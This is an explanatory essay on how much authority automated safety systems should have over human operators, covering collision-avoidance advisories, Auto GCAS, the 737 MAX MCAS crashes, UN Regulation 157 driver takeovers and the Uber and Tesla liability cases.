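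*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) gives some support to that explanation. In an earlier study, pilots let the autopilot fly the advisory in 83 per cent of runs. When they disconnected it, they had generally received confusing guidance from TCAS and conflicting instructions from a controller. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories* (2016) reports a similar pattern. Compliance improved overall, but pilots switched the function off in some of the situations that other pilots had previously flown wrongly by hand.

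This weakens the case that automation would fully solve the problem. The autopilot corrects slow or clumsy flying, but a pilot who believes the advisory is wrong can still reject it. The Tupolev's crew were in much the same position as the simulator pilots who disconnected the autopilot. An automatic climb might have prompted them to reconsider, or they might have switched the autopilot off. Removing the override would prevent that, but it would also stop pilots from rejecting a descent towards high ground.

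The automatic manoeuvre also created work for pilots afterwards. Pritchett found that they had trouble remembering which autopilot modes they had been using before the advisory. The function had also effectively erased speed and altitude targets that controllers had assigned. If the autopilot does not return the aircraft to its clearance, the crew have to rebuild the plan, and the controller cannot resume normal responsibility for separation until the crew have done so.

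### Choosing an advisory from a table

Engineers wrote TCAS as a large set of rules. For its successor family, ACAS X, they instead define a good outcome and have a computer work out in advance the best advisory for each situation. A situation, or state, includes the aircraft's relative altitude and vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any advisory already in force. The designers assign a very high penalty to a collision and lower penalties to unnecessary alerts and reversals. They also estimate how likely each state is to lead to each possible next state.

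The calculation, known as dynamic programming, works backwards from the closest approach. In simplified form, the expected cost *Q* of giving advisory *a* in state *s* is:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

*C* is the immediate cost. *P* is the probability that the aircraft will move to state *s′*, and the last term is the cost of the best advisory there. The sum covers every next state. The computer stores the results in a table, so the onboard equipment doesn't have to repeat the optimisation in flight. The onboard equipment estimates the present state, allowing for sensor errors, and selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

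The best advisory depends on how designers assume pilots will respond. In an invented case, an aircraft is descending towards another. Without a manoeuvre, 50 in 1,000 such encounters end in collision. A correctly flown climb reduces that to one, and a correctly flown faster descent to three, so the climb is the better choice if an autopilot flies the manoeuvre every time. Suppose instead that crews fly it, and that 47 per cent follow an advisory to reverse their descent, 68 per cent follow one to continue it, and the rest do nothing. The climb advisory then leaves about 27 collisions per 1,000 encounters and the descent advisory about 18.

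Those response rates are close to what Londner and Moss found outside parallel approaches. They likewise warn that a system designed around a standard pilot may select an instruction that real pilots are less likely to follow. When they gave each of nearly four million simulated encounters a more realistic probability of a pilot response, they estimated a higher collision risk than when they used an average response rate. The most dangerous encounters tended to be those in which pilots were less likely to respond.

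### Aircraft with nobody on board

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published the standard for the airliner version of ACAS X in 2018. It published standards for the versions for larger uncrewed aircraft (ACAS Xu) in 2020 and small drones in 2022. Londner and Moss wrote in 2017 that researchers were still studying how uncrewed aircraft should respond to advisories, and that the answer might combine automatic and manual responses.

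The short response time is a reason to automate the manoeuvre. If a radio signal takes a second each way, as in the cargo aircraft example, a remote pilot has only three of the usual five seconds to understand the advisory and act. If the link fails, the pilot cannot approve a manoeuvre, so the aircraft has to be able to make one without approval.

A veto is hard to design because another equipped aircraft may already be moving the opposite way by the time the remote pilot sees the advisory. The ban on airline crews flying against an advisory makes equal sense for remote pilots, so designers could let them stop a manoeuvre but not reverse it.

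ACAS Xr, a related version for helicopters and similar aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents. Smith (2023) tested it with helicopter pilots in a simulated electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, using several levels of automation. The pilots responded within the expected five seconds, there were no near mid-air collisions, and performance did not differ between automation levels. When pilots departed from an advisory, they most often did so because they judged they were too close to the ground to keep descending.

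## Aircraft systems that act without asking: automatic ground avoidance and the 737 MAX

An autopilot that flies a collision advisory alerts the crew as the manoeuvre begins, and they know its purpose. Some aircraft also carry software that moves them without first suggesting the manoeuvre to the pilots. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and has saved at least a dozen pilots. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that it is too high. MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Pilots can override both systems.

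### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS exists because pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may become disoriented, concentrate too long on a target, or lose consciousness in a hard turn, in which case a spoken warning cannot help them. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

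The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It performs this manoeuvre only when the predicted path no longer clears the ground by a safe margin.

The designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The FAA VAIL Project, which explains ground avoidance for private aircraft, also puts "Do No Harm" first. The designers put avoiding collisions last because fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, and they would switch off a system that interrupted their attack runs.

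An invented example shows how much the software gains by not waiting for a person. A jet is diving at 45 degrees and 800 feet per second (about 475 knots), and can pull up at five times gravity. If its speed stays constant, the height it loses in the pull-up is:

*h* = (*v*² ÷ *g*) × ln[(*n* − cos *γ*) ÷ (*n* − 1)]

Here *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration of gravity, *n* the strength of the pull in multiples of gravity, and *γ* the dive angle. The result is about 1,400 feet. The software could wait until the jet was down to that height, plus an allowance for the roll and a safety margin. A pilot who needed the five seconds that TCAS allows would fall another 2,800 feet before starting to pull, so a warning would have to sound at about 4,200 feet. An attacking pilot might still be aiming at that height, and most of the warnings would be false alarms.

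Waiting also makes a mistake less likely. A pilot who is awake and has seen the ground will normally have pulled up by then, so a continued dive is good evidence that the pilot needs help. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system pulled the first out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second".

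Automatic ground avoidance leaves pilots no time to veto a manoeuvre before it starts, but they insisted on keeping final authority, according to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. They can stop the manoeuvre with a paddle switch on the control stick, or add their own inputs to it. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The software took over about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete it.

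The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's count as 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The totals were probably updated at different times. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 crashes of this kind. None of these figures shows how often the software pulled up unnecessarily or pilots overrode it.

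### A handling aid with too much authority

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, these engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allowed. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column heavier to pull. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

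According to the FAA's review of the aircraft (2020), MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but a false reading from one of them was enough to activate MCAS.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but even a brief press reset MCAS when they released the switches. If the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later, regardless of where the stabiliser already was. If a pilot removed one degree of a 2.5-degree movement, 1.5 degrees remained, and a second full movement would take the total to four degrees. Repeated movements could leave the pilots unable to hold the nose up with the column.

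MCAS received little scrutiny during certification. AIN (2020) reported that the FAA concentrated on the engines, spoilers and landing gear because Boeing had presented MCAS as a change to an existing trim system that would operate only in limited conditions. Boeing's assessment rated an unintended activation as "major", two categories below "catastrophic".

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how Boeing reached that rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the column or the trim switches, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. The test pilots therefore felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim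 wheel turn, but did not get the false warnings that a faulty sensor would also have caused.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more, according to ThePrint. Lion Air pilots took as long as eight seconds to counter it with the trim switches. The Indonesian report, in a passage quoted by AirInsight, found the delay understandable because the pilots first responded to the growing force on the column by pulling against it.

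### Three flights with a false reading

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| False or conflicting indications | Stall warning, airspeed and altitude | Stall warning, airspeed and altitude | Stall warning, airspeed and altitude, plus a master caution |
| Switches that disconnect the trim motor | Used | Not used | Used, then apparently switched back |
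| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 people killed | 157 people killed |

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's investigators, describes the flight on 28 October from Denpasar to Jakarta. A repair shop had left an undetected 21-degree error in the aircraft's replacement sensor. Just after take-off, a stick shaker began rattling the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and it continued until landing 96 minutes later. The captain worked out that his instruments were wrong and gave control to the copilot.

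While the captain was reaching for the checklists, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told him that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic movements, the copilot said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain recognised a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he reconnected it a few minutes later, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. According to ThePrint, the crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS.

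In Jakarta, the captain told an engineer that the instruments had disagreed, but did not mention the stall warning or his use of the cutout switches. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. The stall warning began as the nose lifted, and when the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They countered with the trim switches, but about five seconds after they released them, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

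The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, as the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2020) noted in a presentation, so the crew had little chance of knowing why the trouble had stopped. They retracted the flaps again, and over the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times. The crew countered every movement, but not fully in the last few cases, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

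The flight of 28 October partly reassured the FAA, which concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could identify the problem and handle it with existing procedures. One crew's success was weak evidence for that, particularly because a third pilot was in the cockpit to point out the dive. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to update their flight manuals to describe the symptoms and tell pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. Regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, also required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions, but not to provide formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

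Four months later, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. After MCAS pushed the nose down again, he trimmed for longer, but the aircraft remained out of trim. The crew discussed and used the cutout switches.

The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, which was the easiest way to undo the movements MCAS had already made. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They could still turn the trim wheel by hand, but this did not work, according to the preliminary findings summarised by KNKT. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs thirty-two seconds before impact, so somebody had apparently switched the motor back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS moved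 the stabiliser again and the nose dropped.

Investigators disagree about the crew's part in the crash. *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022), by Ethiopia's EAIB, attributes the loss of control to the false sensor reading that activated MCAS. The NTSB responded that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. It also objected that airlines had received information about MCAS four months before the crash, and that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane. France's BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance.

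The American objection is reasonable, since the procedure had worked in October and this crew had received instructions. But the pilots needed to remove most of the nose-down trim before using the cutout switches, while the stall warning was sounding and their instruments disagreed. Boeing's simulator tests had not shown whether ordinary crews could do that in time.

### What the redesign removed

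The FAA cleared a redesigned 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. Three of the main changes limit MCAS, and another protects against faults in the flight control computers.

| Flaw | Change | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5° | Activation in all three flights above, where the gaps were 20° and 59° |
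| Pilots reset MCAS when they released the trim switches | MCAS activates once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and moves the stabiliser by no more than 2.5° in total | Repeated movements while a false reading stays high |
| Movements could add up to more than the column could counter | MCAS stops at a limit on stabiliser position | Loss of pitch control through the column |
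| A faulty computer could also run the stabiliser away | The two flight control computers check each other's trim commands | Dependence on a pilot's quick reaction |

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. When they disagree, the software blocks MCAS, which is acceptable because the aircraft rarely needs it in normal flight. The comparison would not help if both sensors had the same fault, perhaps because a workshop had repaired both badly, but the limits on repeated activation and total movement would still apply.

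Boeing also corrected an alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree. The alert was meant to be standard but had worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Pilots received new training and eight new or revised procedures. Even so, the FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

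### What makes an override usable

Both accident crews had overrides that worked as designed. But an override helps only if the crew can recognise that they need it and use it in the time available, and if it is physically sufficient. The Lion Air crew of 29 October could not easily recognise that they needed the cutout switches, because their training had never mentioned MCAS and they were also dealing with a false stall warning. The Ethiopian crew did recognise that they needed the switches, but by then the switches were not sufficient, because they prevented further movement without restoring the trim.

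The time available is harder to judge. The inequality in the opening section considers only one intervention with one deadline. A single MCAS activation looks manageable by that measure, because each movement took about nine seconds and the trim switches were on the control wheel. But the Lion Air crew had to counter MCAS more than 20 times, and each repetition took attention away from working out the cause. Testing one activation in a simulator therefore tells a designer little about how a crew would handle repeated activations.

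Auto GCAS does worse than MCAS on some of these conditions. An unconscious pilot cannot use the paddle switch, and a conscious one has no time to decide whether to use it. This is tolerable because a mistaken pull-up usually takes the aircraft away from danger and is over in seconds, although it could ruin an attack or bring the jet too close to another in formation. When MCAS activated by mistake after take-off, it pushed an airliner towards the ground, and it could do so repeatedly. So the less a person can do to stop an automatic manoeuvre, the less harm it can be allowed to do when it is wrong. The MCAS redesign followed this principle by making a mistaken activation survivable without a quick override.

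The comparison between Auto GCAS and MCAS has limits. Auto GCAS is an emergency system, whereas Boeing added MCAS to make the controls feel right, and nobody counts the flights on which MCAS did this without trouble. Fighter pilots, unlike airline pilots, have ejection seats, train for violent manoeuvres and carry no passengers.

NLR reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not have something like Auto GCAS, but an airliner cannot manoeuvre like a fighter. In the hypothetical dive, pulling out at 2 g would use about 5,100 feet of altitude, compared with 1,400 feet at 5 g. The software would therefore have to act much earlier, when the crew might still be about to recover by themselves, so it would be harder to avoid impeding them.

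## Cars that give the driver ten seconds to take over

The redesign of the 737 MAX made its safety depend less on how quickly pilots react. Regulators face a harder version of this problem with cars that drive themselves on motorways, because the driver may be reading email and has probably never practised taking over. UN Regulation 157, the international standard for such cars, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over and requires the car to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond.

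### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The most important boundary for a driver is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct any errors. United Nations Regulation 171 covers these systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions. The driver may look away, but must take over when the car signals.

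Whether the driver's hands are on the wheel is a poor guide to the level of automation. BMW has sold both Level 2 and Level 3 systems, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). Its Level 2 Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they must keep their eyes on the road. With its Level 3 Personal Pilot, drivers could read email, but only at up to 60 km/h. Unlike a Level 2 driver, who must notice hazards unprompted, a Level 3 driver only has to notice the car's request to take over.

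### From the request to a standstill

Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited cars to 60 km/h. The later version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

The driver authorises the system by switching it on, and must stay in the seat with the belt fastened. The car must check that the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking or head movement, from the last 30 seconds. If it can't confirm this, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds at most it must request a takeover. A driver who falls asleep just after passing a check could therefore be asleep for 45 seconds before the request and 55 seconds before an ordinary automatic stop begins. At 120 km/h, the car would cover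 1.8 km in those 55 seconds. A camera that detects closed eyes could shorten the delay considerably.

The car must also ask the driver to take over when it approaches the limits of what it can handle. If it knows of the limit in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver does nothing. If the problem is unexpected, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects it.

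At a constant 120 km/h, a driver who does not respond would see this sequence:

| Seconds after the request | Distance covered | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and shuts off films and other distractions on its own screens |
| 4 at the latest | 133 m | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration |
| 10 at the earliest | 333 m | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
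| About 18 | 472 m | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² |

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver and may slow down, so it can travel a shorter distance than it would at constant speed. After a severe failure, such as a loss of braking, it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately.

A car that stops in a motorway lane can endanger the traffic behind it, so the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. The car should normally wait three seconds before starting the lane change. Once it has stopped, the system switches itself off, and the driver cannot use it again until they restart the engine.

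If a Level 3 driver ignores a takeover request, the car stops. This is still risky, but much less so than ignoring a resolution advisory that pilots must fly by hand.

### Emergencies are the car's job

Ten seconds is too long to wait in an emergency. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid. At 120 km/h, a stationary lorry meets that definition when it is about 111 metres, or 3.3 seconds, ahead. The car must then brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if appropriate, without waiting for the driver.

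The regulation also specifies when the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it. The other vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the time to collision must be greater than:

*v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would just remove that difference before impact, and the 0.35 seconds presumably allows for a delay before the brakes take effect. If the other vehicle is 36 km/h slower, *v* is 10 and the threshold is about 1.2 seconds (a gap of 12 metres), which would barely give a driver looking at a screen time to look up.

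The ten seconds are for handing over the driving, and the car must still deal with any collision risk that arises while the driver gets ready. A slow response from the driver is therefore tolerable, but only if the sensors detect the hazard. If they miss a lorry altogether, the car will neither brake nor ask the driver to take over.

### When steering or braking counts as an override

For emergency braking, a "conscious" action by the driver is enough. Regulation 157 adds checks on the driver's hands and eyes:

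| Driver's action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Steers | Overrides the car's steering if the force and duration pass a threshold, which varies with the driver's attentiveness |
| Brakes harder than the car | Overrides the car's speed control, and switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Presses the accelerator | May override the speed control, but must not make the car break the regulation's other requirements |
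| Takes hold of the wheel after a request | Switches the system off if the car confirms that the driver is attentive |

A firm push on either pedal also triggers a takeover request, so a driver who accidentally presses one with both hands on a laptop does not suddenly become responsible for steering. The off switch also needs protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press, and the car must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system switches off.

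The regulation's detailed rules limit the driver's ability to override the system, although its introduction says the driver can do so at any time. If the car detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it is allowed to weaken or ignore that input. It can also delay switching off until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger. This is the "hard" protection that drivers in Inagaki's simulator experiments did not fully accept. There is a good case for it here, since a person who has just looked up from a film may swerve into a car that the sensors have been tracking for some time. But a driver who has seen something that the sensors missed may lose the chance to avoid it.

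### How long drivers take

Researchers measure takeover time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver resumes control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent handovers. They put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without another task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the engineering magazine Eureka. They responded more slowly, and their times varied more, when they had another task. Eriksson and Stanton recommended that designers consider the whole range of times instead of the average.

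In a car that followed the timetable above, the slowest driver would have taken control about seven seconds after the car had stopped. That driver may have been able to respond sooner, since nobody in the experiment was under time pressure. Regulation 157 also requires a stronger warning after four seconds, which would probably have hurried some drivers.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined average takeover times from 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or higher. They analysed the data in three ways, including comparisons between conditions within the same study. Drivers took over faster on average when:

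- the situation was more urgent
- they were not holding a device
- they were not doing a visual task
- they had already experienced a takeover during the experiment
- the request came with sound or vibration.

Age had no consistent effect on takeover times. The effect of urgency fits the long takeover times in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study, where conditions were calm. Zhang and colleagues called for more research into the difference between what drivers can do and what they are motivated to do.

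The effect of earlier takeovers suggests that some experiments overestimate how well drivers would take over on the road. A volunteer who has just had one takeover request expects another, whereas a car owner may go for weeks without any. Bainbridge's point about rare interventions also applies to car owners, who, unlike the operators Bainbridge discussed, do not practise in a simulator.

Average takeover times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and these drivers matter most for safety. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages in the data, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that times also varied more in conditions with longer averages.

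An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The share of drivers who need more than ten seconds is:

*P*(*T* > 10) = 1 − Φ[ln(10 ÷ *m*) ÷ *σ*]

*T* is the takeover time, *m* is the median, *σ* sets the relative spread, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. With *m* = 4 seconds and *σ* = 0.4, about 1 per cent of drivers take longer than ten seconds. If watching a film on a tablet raises the median to six seconds and the relative spread stays the same, about 10 per cent do. The average rises by only about two seconds, but the number of automatic stops increases ninefold.

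### Hands back before the mind

A driver can put both hands on the wheel in two seconds and still not know that a motorcycle is passing on the left. Martens and Zhang noted that their meta-analysis covered how long drivers took to take over, not how well they did it. In simulator experiments by Gold and colleagues, drivers given less warning reacted sooner but drove worse than those given more. Drivers taking over from automation also did worse than a comparison group that had not been using it.

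In a Level 3 car, responding quickly to a takeover request could be more dangerous than responding slowly. If the driver does nothing, the car protects them by continuing to drive and then stopping. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds gives up most of that protection, although automatic emergency braking must stay on.

The attentiveness check in Regulation 157 only partly addresses this. The car may treat drivers as attentive if their gaze is mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head movement is mainly directed towards the driving task. A camera can confirm where drivers are looking, but not whether they have worked out which lane is free. The car can therefore measure the execution part of the opening section's time budget directly, but can only infer the understanding part. A stricter test could keep confused drivers from taking over too soon, but it would also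 lock out some drivers who had understood the situation.

### The cars that went off sale

By late 2026, the two German manufacturers that sold Level 3 cars had dropped the feature from their new models, and Chinese Level 3 cars were still in pilots and tests.

| Manufacturer | Maximum speed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz (Drive Pilot) | 95 km/h | Dropped from the updated S-Class |
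| BMW (Personal Pilot) | 60 km/h | Dropped from the updated 7 Series |
| Changan | 50 km/h | Pilot on designated expressways in Chongqing |
| BAIC (Arcfox) | 80 km/h | Approved for three routes in Beijing |
| BYD | 120 km/h | Testing |
| Volkswagen in China | Not announced | Testing, with first deliveries planned for the second half of 2027 |

Mercedes was the first to offer such a system in the United States, where it introduced Drive Pilot in late 2023. Drive Pilot was still the only one for private cars there when Mercedes withdrew it in January 2026, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW dropped its own system with the 7 Series update that spring, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

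Price and limited use probably discouraged buyers. BMW charged €6,000 for a system that worked only in slow motorway traffic, while its replacement, a Level 2 system that works at 130 km/h, was expected to cost about €1,450. S&P Global (2026) reported that regular deactivations also disappointed customers of the German systems, and that Stellantis had shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025. None of these reports attributes the withdrawals to crashes or slow takeovers, so they are better evidence about price and usefulness than about whether ten seconds is enough.

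WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system, for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h). In the meantime, Mercedes plans to offer American drivers a hands-free Level 2 system in spring 2027 that works at up to 85 mph, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. General Motors intends to introduce an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, as Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

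China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* describes this as approval for sale, but Caixin Global (2025) reported that private buyers could not buy Changan's first 46 cars and only professionally certified drivers could operate them. In October 2026, the government was still working on a second batch of approvals, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*. BYD's permit covers only testing, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (December 2026).

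Regulators have continued to prepare for wider use. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A Chinese standard that takes effect in July 2027 will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether drivers are ready to take over, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*.

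For now, most people who buy automated driving buy Level 2 and remain responsible for whatever the car misses. In October 2025, a Changan car on an expressway in Jiangxi Province failed to detect a broken-down lorry in its lane while its driving assistance was on. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the crash killed a family of three. The official investigation found that distraction and over-reliance on the system were the primary causes, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*.

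### Tempe and the moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame an accident on an operator who had only limited control over what the automated system did. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

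The death of Elaine Herzberg is often treated as a clear case. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to intervene if it made a mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and later accounts of it give this sequence:

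| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The software detects Herzberg, but keeps changing its classification of her and never predicts her path correctly |
| 1.5 | It plans to steer around her as if she were a stationary object |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent |
| 0.2 | It alerts the operator that the car is slowing down |

Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency braking and steering because these features behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash. The car could therefore only slow gradually. It was travelling at 40 mph 1.2 seconds before impact, which puts it roughly 21 metres from Herzberg. If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 10 mph. Volvo's own emergency braking might also have helped, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving.

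Uber had thus taken authority away from the software and relied on the operator instead. The alert gave her 0.2 seconds, too little time to react. Her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, but she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

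Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's test unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

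Elish's concept fits this outcome better than it fits Vasquez's position in the car. She was the only one to face criminal punishment, although Uber had decided how much would depend on her. But she could see the road and could have steered or braked at any time, so her control was not limited in the way that the cargo aircraft supervisor's was. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, which is within Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective watching. A second operator might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian, which is a strong reason to hold Uber responsible as well as Vasquez.

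### A jury divides the fault

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a civil court can divide responsibility that a criminal conviction places on one person. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Level 2 Autopilot on. He bent down for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

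Tesla argued that McGee's negligence caused the crash and that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. If so, he overrode the car without paying attention to the road, the kind of input that Regulation 157 is meant to guard against at Level 3. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

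In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and assigned the rest to McGee, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owes about $243 million in total. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

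McGee had real control and used it badly, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the fault but still held Tesla liable, so this is hardly a moral crumple zone. The jurors rejected the idea that a driver's duty to supervise relieves the manufacturer of its duty to expect poor supervision. Establishing that took a lawsuit of several years, however, and the verdict may not stand.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The objection has some merit, because manufacturers need to know in advance what the law requires. But if the law required only what is common practice, manufacturers could escape responsibility for weak driver monitoring as long as their competitors'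 was equally weak.

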